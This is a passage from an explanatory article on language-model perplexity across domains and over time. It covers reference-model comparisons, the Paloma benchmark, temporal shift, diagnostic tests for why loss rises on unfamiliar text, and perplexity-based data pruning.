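| HumanEval (programming problems) | 13.54 | 0.11 | 8.99 | 0.41 |
| CNN-DailyMail (news) | 14.27 | 0.16 | 11.19 | 0.24 |
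| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 16.01 | 0.27 | 11.48 | 0.33 |
| CodeSearchNet (documented code) | 20.79 | 0.54 | 13.26 | 0.45 |
| C4 (web pages) | 21.53 | 0.57 | 17.18 | 0.23 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 24.48 | 0.70 | 17.90 | 0.31 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 24.77 | 0.71 | 19.15 | 0.26 |

On four of the 11 outside corpora, the 1.7B model had a lower perplexity than on text like its training data. A likely explanation is that judgments of the European Court of Human Rights repeat the same formulas and school maths problems use simple language, so any competent model can predict them easily. The lower perplexity is not good evidence that a model trained on educational web pages knows the court's case law better than it knows such pages. The scoring method may also have lowered perplexity. Lu and Liu filled each input of 8,192 tokens with consecutive text from a corpus, so the model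 could learn the format of a short maths problem from the problems before it.

Splitting each cross-entropy into its entropy floor and excess loss shows what went wrong:

domain gap = (floor outside − floor inside) + (excess loss outside − excess loss inside)

Only the second bracket depends on the model, and the lowest achievable loss in each domain is unknown. A raw gap of 0.70 nats on scientific papers could therefore come from a weak model of science or from a good model tested on less predictable text.

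### Comparing two models on the same text

Because the lowest achievable loss on a text is unknown, researchers score a second model, the reference model, on the same text and subtract its loss. The unknown minimum cancels, leaving only the difference between the two models' excess losses.

The last column of the table does this with the 8B model as the reference, and the results differ greatly from the domain gaps. The 1.7B model has its largest domain gaps on biomedical questions and scientific papers, but it trails the 8B model there by 0.26 and 0.31 nats, about the same as the 0.29 nats on in-domain text. It trails furthest on the questions in 11 languages (0.49 nats), where its domain gap was zero, followed by the two code corpora (0.45 and 0.41).

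Subtracting the in-domain difference as well gives a relative gap, which measures how much further the model falls behind the reference model on out-of-domain text than on in-domain text. This gap is 0.02 nats for scientific papers (0.31 − 0.29) and 0.20 nats for the multilingual questions (0.49 − 0.29). It equals the model's domain gap minus the reference model's domain gap.

The 8B model trained on the same web pages as the 1.7B model, so the difference between their losses leaves out any excess loss they share because of gaps in that data. Since the 8B model's excess loss can't be negative, the difference is only a lower bound on the 1.7B model's excess loss. On scientific papers, that excess is at least about 0.31 nats and could be much larger. A reference model trained on scientific papers would better measure how much the web-trained model is missing.

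Lu and Liu's results also show that lower perplexity inside the training domain does not guarantee lower perplexity outside it. On DM Mathematics, the 8B model did slightly worse than the 1.7B model. When Lu and Liu trained the 1.7B design on 300 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, its in-domain perplexity fell from 12.1 to 10.2, but its perplexity on DM Mathematics rose from 9.5 to 10.4.

The gap between in-domain and outside perplexity can widen even while a model improves on outside text. For the 8B design, the same increase in training lowered in-domain perplexity from 9.1 to 6.8 and the average over the 11 outside corpora from 11.7 to 10.1. The ratio of outside to in-domain perplexity grew from 1.29 to 1.49 because the in-domain score improved faster. Someone tracking only the ratio would have mistaken this for a loss of generality.

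Lu and Liu's study mainly tested distillation, in which a model learns partly from the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each next token. They conclude that distillation improves prediction of outside text more readily than prediction of in-domain text. With an 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, the 1.7B model's perplexity improved by 4.2% in-domain and by an average of 8.9% on the outside corpora. Most of that advantage came from three corpora, with improvements of 23.8% on the multilingual questions, 21.7% on CodeSearchNet and 16.7% on HumanEval. The improvement on the other eight averaged 4.5%, hardly more than the in-domain figure. For this teacher, then, the extra benefit was on code and on languages other than English, and the 8.9% average overstates the benefit on unfamiliar text in general.

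### Paloma

Paloma, first posted by Magnusson and colleagues in 2023, is the most complete public benchmark for comparing models domain by domain. Its validation and test sets together contain about 124 million tokens, all English or code. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each domain in each set, because a random sample of all the text would have left rare domains with too little for a stable score.

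The method removed training documents that overlapped with the test text, which made up between 0.002% and 2.75% of the documents in the cleaned collections. The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses. The method skips code, where short repeated lines would produce many false matches. It also tends to remove long, often-quoted documents, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, so they advise caution in using it for models intended for the public.

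They also trained six models for comparison, each with 1 billion parameters, the same tokenizer and about 150 billion tokens of training. Three were trained on collections that come entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (C4, mC4 and Falcon RefinedWeb). The other three were trained on collections that add curated sources such as books, academic papers and code (The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma). The models differ only in their training data, so when two of them have different losses on the same text from a domain, the cause must be the training data or chance.

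On the pooled score, the three web-only models stood apart from the others. The scores for individual domains showed that the web-only models' trouble came in extreme failures on particular kinds of text:

- The model trained on C4 had the perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers. Its vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have done far better.
- The models trained on Falcon RefinedWeb and mC4 had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on code in Max, a programming language for music.

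A simple average over domains is not much more informative than a pooled score when one domain's perplexity is this large. RedPajama has seven domains in Paloma, and the arXiv result alone would push their average perplexity above 55,000, whatever the model scored on the other six.

Scores on some individual domains also got worse during training. Between about 20 and 150 billion training tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4 model on 43. The other four models had six such cases in total. For example, the mC4 model became better at predicting a Reddit forum about science but worse at predicting one about dating. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that the filters used to build mC4 had removed pages containing terms common in discussions of dating and sexuality.

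They tested the effect of size with Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Increasing the size from 160 million to 7 billion parameters lowered the loss on every domain, but the loss typically fell about twice as fast on the domain that gained most as on the one that gained least. They did not remove test text from Pythia's training data, so these results are less reliable than those from their own six models. Lu and Liu's results on DM Mathematics suggest that loss may not fall with size on every domain.

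Paloma also uses the six models' median perplexity on each domain as a rough substitute for the unknown entropy floor, to indicate how hard the text is. A model that stays a steady distance from the median on every domain is better or worse overall. If a model is close to the median on most domains but far above it on a few, it has probably missed something in training, and the web-only models often showed this pattern. The median can't reveal a weakness that most of the six models share, which is a real possibility because three of them are web-only.

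Magnusson and colleagues think perplexity is best for showing what a model is learning. They don't claim that a better score on a domain means a model has the skills that the domain's writers value. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed Paloma, used the benchmark in 2024 to evaluate the first version of OLMo. For outside text, Lu and Liu chose their own corpora instead of using Paloma. Their corpora cover fewer domains but include languages other than English.

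### Time as a domain

People write about different things as time passes, and researchers call the resulting change in language temporal shift.

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues measured how well a language model predicts text written after its training data. They trained a model with 287 million parameters on documents from before the end of September 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. They also trained a control model on the same quantity of text, including some from 2018 and 2019, and scored it on the same test documents. They needed the control because some months have longer documents or are harder for other reasons, so comparing the first model's perplexity on January 2018 with its perplexity on December 2019 would not isolate the effect of time.

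| Text | Control's training data from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Scientific abstracts (arXiv) | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |
| News (CustomNews) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |

The older model was worse on all three, and it fell further behind the control on test months further from its training period. The gap also depends partly on the share of recent text in the control's training data, so 16% is not a fixed penalty for being two years out of date.

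Increasing the model's size did not remove the penalty, and a smaller model with recent data could beat one 60% larger without it. Politics and sport went out of date faster than lifestyle topics. The worst results were on 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. In the WMT news test, the model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still within the model's memory, because the model could copy it, and above 2,700 if not. Today's models can process far more text at once, so they should do better on repeated new words, though a first mention is still hard.

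Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, repeated the measurement on a much larger scale, with 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models from scratch with seven different data cutoff dates. For each month of test text, they subtracted the loss of a reference model trained on data from the whole period. This removes the effect of how hard each month's text is to predict, as the control model did in the 2021 study. The table shows the average difference for the 3-billion-parameter models. A positive number means that the model predicted the text worse than the reference did.

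| Text | Up to the model's cutoff (nats) | After the model's cutoff (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | −0.003 | 0.163 |
| News sites | −0.007 | 0.107 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| PyTorch documentation | 0.035 | 0.196 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.008 | 0.015 |

On web pages from before their cutoff, the older models did as well as the reference. On later pages their perplexity was about 18% higher (e^0.163 = 1.18). The increase was about 7% on Wikipedia. It was larger for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, than for any other text in the table, and almost zero for NumPy, a much older library. Date is therefore a useful dividing line for only some kinds of text. For predicting text from a mathematics forum, web crawls from before 2016 were the most useful training data.

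The figure for web pages also reflects both changes in language and changes in what the crawl collected. For example, Wikipedia and news pages became much rarer in the crawls in 2017. A model can therefore do worse on later web pages partly because they come from different sites.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, and reports its bits per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*, grouped by decade. Bits per byte rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Because this is one model scored on different texts, the levelling off could also come from the descriptions themselves, if those of recent events happen to be easier to predict. It therefore doesn't establish that events stop getting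 harder to predict after about 40 years. Some later material had also leaked into the training data, including information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war, which would make the rise look smaller than it is.

Researchers can also use perplexity to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a method from 2024 that scores a model on versions of the same material from different months. The month with the lowest relative perplexity is the model's effective cutoff, which may differ from the date its developer announces.

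*When to Review* (2026) gives an example of a date-based test that has expired. It tested a version of Llama 3.2 on TemporalWiki, a 2022 benchmark built from successive snapshots of Wikipedia. The snapshots its developers had released were all older than the model's training cutoff, so the test could measure whether the model retained old facts, but no longer whether it coped with new ones.

Accuracy tests suggest that the training cutoff is not a sharp boundary. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models answered questions about medical guidelines less accurately the more recent the guideline was. The decline was roughly linear, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. One possible reason is that online discussion of a new guideline takes years to accumulate, so guidelines issued shortly before a model's cutoff are thinly covered in its training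 data.

The way evaluators write questions can also affect whether accuracy falls after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers from a period of 26 months. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions fell for papers from after the cutoff, but the decline disappeared when a language model wrote the questions from the same papers. Perplexity on the papers is closer to the fill-in-the-blank test, since both depend on predicting the exact words of the original.

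## Why perplexity rises on unfamiliar text

A gap in perplexity between domains shows that a model predicted one kind of text worse than another. At least five causes can produce the same gap, and they have different remedies. More training data could supply missing facts, for example, but no amount of data would make a list of random serial numbers predictable. Perplexity can't separate the causes because it is calculated from a single average of the token losses. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the losses on individual tokens, and at how they change with a different model, more context, a little extra training or different wording.

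### An average over 100 tokens

Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 1.6 nats per token on its in-domain validation set, a perplexity of 5.0. An evaluator then scores it on 100 tokens of specialist text. Ten of the tokens are unfamiliar terms, and the model gives each a probability of about 1 in 400, a loss of 6 nats. The other 90 tokens have a loss of 1.5 nats each.

| | Tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
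|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar terms | 10 | 6.0 | 60 |
| All other tokens | 90 | 1.5 | 135 |
| Whole text | 100 | 1.95 | 195 |

The perplexity of the specialist text is e^1.95, or 7.0. That is 42% higher than the in-domain perplexity, although nine tokens in ten have a lower loss than the in-domain average. Ten average in-domain tokens would have a total loss of 16 nats, so the terms add 44. The total loss of the other 90 tokens is 9 nats lower than that of 90 average in-domain tokens, so the net increase is 35 nats, or 0.35 per token.

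This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the in-domain average also includes some hard tokens. If 2 of every 100 in-domain tokens had a loss of 6 nats and the rest had a loss of 1.51, the average would still be 1.6. The model would then predict ordinary tokens about equally well in both texts, and the whole gap would come from the specialist text having ten hard tokens per hundred instead of two.

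A model with a loss of exactly 1.95 nats on every token would also have a perplexity of 7.0, but it would need quite different treatment. Even a list of the ten high-loss tokens doesn't show why their loss was high. A token with a probability of 1 in 400 could be a digit in a patient's record number, part of a drug's name, an old spelling, a date that wasn't in the training data, or the result of a calculation that the model can't do.

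### Five causes

Some text has a higher entropy floor, which makes it harder for any model to predict. In a parts catalogue, any model loses at least 2.3 nats on average on each random digit of a serial number. Ordinary statements of fact can also continue in more than one way. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) analyses simple training sentences about entities and their relations, in which the context determines the next token everywhere except at three positions. After an entity's name, for example, any of its relations could follow. If there are four, all equally likely, a model that had learned every fact would still lose 1.39 nats there. To check for this cause, an evaluator can score other strong models on the same text, including one trained on that kind of text. If they all do badly on the same tokens, the text is probably hard to predict, though the models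 may share a weakness.

A text may also use words that were rare in the training data, or that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Levchenko (2026), in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, compared 374 sentences from eighteenth-century Russian books with modern versions of the same sentences. The old spelling uses letters that Russian has since dropped. It produced 36% more tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, which breaks those letters into bytes, and 25% more with the tokenizer of Qwen, a family of open models. Perplexity can hide this increase because it averages the loss over tokens. The small Qwen model that Levchenko tested had a mean perplexity of 38.2 on the old sentences and 36.7 on the modern ones. But the old sentences had a quarter more tokens, so their total loss was roughly a quarter higher. Breaking down total loss by type of token shows whether vocabulary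 is responsible.

Perplexity can rise when familiar content comes in an unfamiliar form, such as a dialect, an old spelling or a different layout. In an extreme case, a web-trained model could predict one collection of academic papers but not another that was full of LaTeX. To test whether form is the cause, one can rewrite the text in a familiar form, keep the content, and score it again.

Perplexity may rise because the model lacks the facts. In "The treaty was signed in the city of", every word is common and the grammar is simple. A model that has not learned which city it was might spread its probability evenly over 200 plausible cities and incur a loss of 5.3 nats on the name, while a model that has learned it would incur almost none. An evaluator can test for this by stating the fact earlier in the context. If the loss on the name then drops and the loss elsewhere hardly changes, the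 missing fact caused the high loss.

Finally, the model may lack a skill or not have learned the structure of the text. The context then contains everything needed to predict the next token, but the model can't work it out. This can happen with the next line of a proof, the bracket that closes an expression in code, or a word ending in a language whose grammar the model has barely seen. The text "17 × 24 =" has one correct continuation, so its floor is close to zero, but a model that can't multiply will have a high loss on "408". Adding background facts won't help. Writing out the intermediate steps (17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68) may help, and if it does, the model could add but could not break the problem down.

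The table shows how the loss on the hard tokens should change under each of four tests. The causes are mixed in real texts, so the changes are usually partial.

| Cause | Reference model trained on the domain | Later in the same document | After brief fine-tuning | After rewriting in a familiar form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less predictable text | About as high | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
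| Rare or split vocabulary | Lower | Falls on terms that recur | Falls on terms in the sample | Falls if common words can replace the terms |
| Unfamiliar form | Lower | Falls | Falls quickly | Falls |
| Missing facts | Lower if its training covered them | Falls only where the text repeats them | Falls little on other documents | Stays high |
| Missing skill or structure | Lower if it has the skill | Falls for simple patterns | Falls little | Stays high |

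### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Subtracting a second model's loss on the same text cancels the unknown floor. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, used this subtraction to choose training text. They had 48 million tokens of proceedings from the European Parliament and 3.4 billion tokens of news, and they wanted the news sentences that were most like the proceedings. The existing method was to train a model on the proceedings and keep the news sentences with the lowest perplexity. This favours sentences that are easy for any model. Moore and Lewis therefore trained another model on a random sample of the news, about as large as the parliamentary collection, and gave each sentence s the score

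score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s)

H_I is the cross-entropy per word under the parliamentary model, and H_N is the same measure under the news model. A low score means that the parliamentary model predicts the sentence unusually well for its difficulty.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that part of the news collection N reads just like the parliamentary text I. The probability that a sentence belongs to that part is then

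P(s | I) × (the part's share of N) / P(s | N)

The share is the same for every sentence, so the ranking depends only on the ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N). The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the sentence's length. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, dividing by length changed the correlation between the difference in log probability and sentence length from −0.92 to 0.04. Choosing sentences by the undivided difference worked no better than choosing at random.

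Moore and Lewis then trained models on the selected news and measured their perplexity on parliamentary text from a later year.

| News used for training | Share of the news collection | Perplexity on parliamentary text |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 135 |
| Sentences with the lowest perplexity under the parliamentary model | 36% | 124 |
| Sentences chosen by an earlier method of Dietrich Klakow | 21% | 111 |
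| Sentences with the lowest difference score | under 7% | 101 |

They tested only perplexity and left open whether a translation system using the models would translate better.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a similar subtraction to recognise inputs unlike the training data. They trained a model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested whether it gave lower probabilities to DNA from classes discovered later. A random sequence from a known class had a higher probability than a random one from a new class only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's probabilities depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C, which varies widely among bacteria and has little to do with whether a class is new.

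To remove this effect, the researchers trained a background model on copies of the same DNA in which they had replaced letters at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. The changes destroyed the distinctive patterns and left the general composition. They then scored each sequence by the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. The 62.6% rose to 75.5%. The effect was much larger on images. A model trained on pictures of clothing had given higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing, because pictures of digits contain more plain black background, which is easy to predict. Its success rate rose from 8.9% to 99.4%.

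The ratio isolates the distinctive patterns only if both models capture the background equally well, as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a user must first identify the background statistics and then train a model of them. Ren and colleagues suggest that very frequent words form the background in written text, but they tested the method only on DNA and images.

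Evaluators can compare two models' losses token by token. Suppose a reference model trained on the specialist field loses 2 nats on each of the ten terms and 1.5 on every other token. Its cross-entropy is 1.55, which is 0.40 below the first model's 1.95, and the terms account for the entire difference. The terms were therefore predictable to a model trained on enough text from the field. If the reference model also lost 6 nats on each term, the comparison would not show whether a better model could predict them.

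### Loss by position

A model may adapt to an unfamiliar text as it reads. Evaluators can measure this by averaging the loss at each token position across many documents and checking whether it falls from beginning to end. A common version, which Olsson and colleagues used in 2022, compares the loss on early and late tokens, such as the 50th and the 500th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies it to 10,000 documents, cut to the same length, and subtracts a baseline model's fall in loss. A baseline is useful because most text becomes easier to predict with more context. When measuring a domain gap, the equivalent baseline is the same model's fall in loss on in-domain text.

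Documents often open with titles and introductions, which differ from the text in the middle, and this can distort the curve of loss against position. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses a collection whose developers randomly shifted the starting point of each sequence, so that tokens at every position are about equally hard to predict from the same amount of context. A lower loss at token 100 than at token 90 then means that the ten extra tokens of context helped. If the curve is flat, the earlier text may contain nothing useful, or the model may be unable to use it.

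A falling curve is also ambiguous, because the model may be copying from earlier in the context. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same data. For one of them, they left out the loss on every token that copying could predict, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the same context. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. This model was much worse at repeating text, and its improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens shrank during training, while the ordinary model's improvement rose sharply.

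Yet both models could infer a pattern from a few examples. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other countries with theirs, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the other 19.5%. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other 22.1%. On tokens that copying could not predict, the two models improved with position by statistically indistinguishable amounts. The usual early-to-late difference therefore mostly measures copying, so an evaluator who wants to detect adaptation to a style or subject should calculate it only on tokens that copying cannot predict.

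Copying can reverse the result of the 100-token example. Suppose the ten hard tokens are one term repeated ten times, and the model's loss is 6 nats on the first occurrence and 0.5 on each of the other nine. The total loss is then 145.5 nats and the perplexity is 4.3, which is lower than on in-domain text. With ten different terms, the perplexity was 7.0.

Some adaptation goes beyond copying. Scheibner and colleagues suggest that a long text may gradually reveal which of many word distributions it came from. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow fall of the loss over long contexts to the predictor's shrinking uncertainty about the grammar that generated the text, assuming that this uncertainty dominates when the context is long. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) predicts how fast the loss should fall, but so far only for text like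 the training data.

Training also affects how much a model can adapt. Scheibner and colleagues tracked a model with 1.7 billion parameters through its training. Its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. A briefly trained model may therefore adapt little to any text. The loss on poems seemed to level off with more context, but the curve doesn't show whether this was due to the poems or the model's training.

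An evaluator can also tell the model in advance what kind of text to expect. Levchenko placed a short Italian introduction before each of 732 seventeenth-century sentences, stating that the text was Italian and from that century, and perplexity fell by 58% on average. The old sentences had averaged 2.42 times the perplexity of modern versions, so this fall would bring them almost level with modern versions that had no introduction. But she scored the sentences one at a time, and any introduction gives a short sentence context it would otherwise lack. The sentence with the highest perplexity, 2,697.5, was a 31-character fragment, while a 239-character sentence of theological prose had a perplexity of 17.1. Adding the same introduction to the modern sentences would show how much of the fall came from the date.

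*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models adapt to dialect by calculating perplexity for four combinations of opening and continuation, with each part in either standard or African American English. A model that adapts should have lower perplexity on continuations that match the dialect of the opening. The cleanest comparison changes only the dialect of the opening and keeps the continuation the same, so that differences in difficulty between continuations don't affect the result.

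### Brief fine-tuning on a small sample

Brief fine-tuning tests whether a small amount of text can teach the model what it lacks. The evaluator collects documents from the new domain, sets most of them aside, trains the model briefly on the rest, and measures its perplexity on the documents set aside. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 training documents shows how quickly the perplexity gap closes.

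A model can use a small sample to learn features that recur in every document, such as layout, common terms and style. It learns few of the facts that appear only in other documents, and it rarely learns a difficult skill. If training on a small sample lowered the loss on the ten specialist terms from 6 nats to 3 and left the loss on the other tokens unchanged, the perplexity would fall from 7.0 to 5.2, so almost the entire gap would have come from something easy to learn.

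This test can mislead in several ways. If the sample and the test documents share an author or a subject, the model may learn names and facts that reappear in the test. A learning rate that is too high, or too many passes over a tiny sample, can raise the loss on new documents even when the sample contains useful patterns. The extra training may also help for reasons unrelated to the domain, so the evaluator should fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same amount of in-domain text for comparison. The remaining loss may come from missing facts, missing skills or the floor, and fine-tuning can't distinguish these causes.

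### Loss by token type

Grouping tokens by type shows which kinds are hardest to predict. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports both overall perplexity and perplexity on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), which were much harder to predict than the average token. The study added a training objective meant to teach concepts and compared the resulting models with ones that had continued ordinary next-token training. The concept-trained models' overall perplexity was about 1 to 2 points higher, so it did not show their improvement on content words. Their content-word perplexity fell steadily as the researchers gave the new objective more weight, both on text like the training data and on other text.

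That study counts only content words that are a single token. Tokenizers usually split rare specialist terms into several tokens, so this definition can leave out the tokens that matter most. For an unfamiliar domain, it is better to add up the loss over all the tokens in a word and then group whole words. Grouping words by their frequency in the training data is also useful. If the loss is concentrated on rare words, vocabulary is a likely cause, although those words often carry the facts too.

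Vocabulary differences can be measured without a language model. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, count how often each word occurs in a training collection and in a target text, and calculate

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the word's share of the target text and P(w) is its share of the training collection. A word that makes up 1% of both contributes 0.07 bits. A word that makes up 1% of the target but only one in ten million words of the training collection contributes 0.23 bits. Kim and colleagues count words instead of tokens because a token-based score mixes real differences in vocabulary with the effects of where the tokenizer happens to cut words. In their experiments, four training collections contained nearly all the words in the target texts and differed mainly in how often they used them. An unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore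 usually a matter of rare words rather than absent ones. The measure ignores word order, so it can't detect unfamiliar grammar, and a change of subject alters it as much as a change of style.

Researchers can also remove one type of word. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a separate model on each author's work and compares the models' losses on unseen text by every author. It then repeats the experiment with only content words, only function words (such as "the" and "of"), and only parts of speech. When a placeholder replaces every content word, any remaining difference in loss can't come from the topic's vocabulary.

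### Rewriting the same content

The most direct test of form is to score two versions of the same content. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). She tested nine base models from three families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and all had a higher loss on the AAVE versions. The average gap was 0.56 nats per token, equivalent to 75% higher perplexity, and the gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across models. It was no smaller for the larger models or the newer families as a group.

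Yang also checked whether the tokenizer was responsible by having nine instruction-tuned models read the problems one character at a time. The models were still more uncertain about the next token in the African American version in 93% of pairs, the same share as with normal tokens, so unfamiliar vocabulary pieces can't be the whole explanation. Character-by-character text is also unlike the models' training data, so the test doesn't measure exactly how much of the difference is due to the tokenizer.

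In another experiment, she calculated how training on each version would change a base model's parameters. The changes for two versions of the same problem were less alike (a similarity of 0.35) than those for two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the characters at random had almost the same effect as the dialect (0.36). For these models, the form of a text affected the parameter changes more than its content did.

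Part of the loss gap might also arise because the problems come from popular reasoning benchmarks. The models' training data may have included the standard versions, which would lower the loss on those versions only. Accuracy was also 3.09 percentage points lower on the African American English versions, compared with a drop of at most 1.23 points for versions with random typing errors or translations. A high loss caused by unfamiliar form is therefore not always harmless, although the drop in accuracy was small next to the increase in perplexity.

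Levchenko's study of Italian separates spelling from the rest of the style. Her main test used the 732 old sentences and modern versions of them, which GPT-5-mini wrote and she checked by hand. For the hardest of her five books, an academic work from 1687, she also made a version that changed only the old long s and kept the original words and syntax.

| Version of the 1687 text | Mean perplexity |
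|---|---|
| Original | 174.8 |
| Modern letter s, old words and syntax | 194.0 |
| Fully modernised | 53.4 |

Correcting the spelling made the text harder for the model. Levchenko suggests that the old spelling, words and syntax together signal a historical text, while the corrected version looks modern but still uses archaic words. The old letter caused about 79% of the extra tokens in the Italian books, but it did not explain their high perplexity. Genre mattered more than age. The 1687 book had 3.22 times the perplexity of its modernised version, while a book of descriptive portraits from 1689 had only 1.81 times the perplexity of its own.

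The model's internal representations of the old and modern Italian sentences were very similar, scoring 0.94, while unrelated sentences scored between 0.22 and 0.35. Levchenko concludes that models can search and sort historical texts even when they predict them badly. The similarity is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model could answer a detailed question about a passage.

The method of averaging also matters for her Russian result. The ratio of old to modern perplexity averaged 1.25, yet the two mean perplexities, 38.2 and 36.7, were almost equal. Ratios can average more than 1 even when there is no overall difference. For example, 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. The Italian gap doesn't depend on this choice, since dividing the means also gives more than 2.

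The main weakness of the rewriting test is that rewriting can itself lower perplexity, especially when a language model does it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2, an older model. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's versions, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) also found much lower perplexity in text that a LLaMA model had rephrased. Some of the gap that the test attributes to unfamiliar style therefore comes from the rewriting itself. The largest effect in *Voice Under Revision*, from 22.8 to 17.7, is 0.25 nats. Levchenko's 2.42-fold gap is 0.88 nats, so this bias probably explains only part of it, though the two studies used different languages and scoring models. A good control is to have the same system rewrite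 some in-domain text and subtract the resulting fall in loss from the gap.

### Low perplexity from repetition and boilerplate

A low score can be just as misleading. Legal notices, licence terms and page menus are nearly identical across thousands of documents, so a model can predict them almost perfectly without understanding the documents' subject. Repetition within a document also lowers perplexity. A 100-token paragraph with a loss of 2.5 nats per token has a perplexity of 12.2. If the paragraph appears twice and the model predicts the second copy with a loss of 0.05 nats per token, the perplexity over both copies is 3.6.

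In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity can be useless as a measure of writing quality. They studied methods that push a model's output towards a chosen topic, and measured the perplexity of the output with a separate model. One method made a model repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", and such highly repetitive text can have a low perplexity. Another produced original descriptions, such as one comparing a sound to a sock sliding across a drawer, and these tended to have a high perplexity. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Fluency was judged by another language model, whose ratings agreed substantially with the researchers' own.

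A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It worked well because repetition was the main fault in the output, and it might miss subtler faults. For human-written text, an evaluator can use it to flag repetitive documents, and can compare the ordinary loss with the loss on tokens that copying could not predict. If only the ordinary loss is low for a domain, the model's low perplexity there comes from repetition.

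### Perplexity-based data pruning

Developers also use perplexity to choose training text, often assuming that high perplexity means low quality. *SynthCoder* (2025), for example, discards the 5% of its code-completion examples with the highest perplexity, on the grounds that more of them contain errors. It also discards the lowest 5%, because the model has already learned them. Incorrect programs do tend to have high perplexity, but so do correct programs in rare languages.

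Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, tested whether high perplexity indicates low quality in two large training collections, The Pile and Dolma. They trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on a random part of each collection and used it to score the rest. They then trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on only the documents with the lowest, middle or highest perplexities. The best results came from the half with the highest perplexity for The Pile and the middle half for Dolma. If high perplexity meant low quality, the documents with the lowest perplexity should have worked best.

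The table compares training on the full collection with training on the best half. The task scores are average accuracies on 33 question-answering tests, adjusted so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

| Collection and model size | Average task score | Symbolic problem-solving score | Perplexity on the original collection's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 1 billion | 13.7 → 15.6 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 7.8 → 8.5 |
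| The Pile, 3 billion | 18.6 → 20.7 | 4.9 → 2.9 | – |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 13.8 → 15.4 | 3.6 → 3.4 | 13.5 → 14.3 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 19.2 → 19.8 | 4.4 → 3.3 | – |

Pruning improved the average task score in every case, but perplexity on the original test set got worse. The worse perplexity is not surprising, because pruning changes the mixture of text the model learns to predict.

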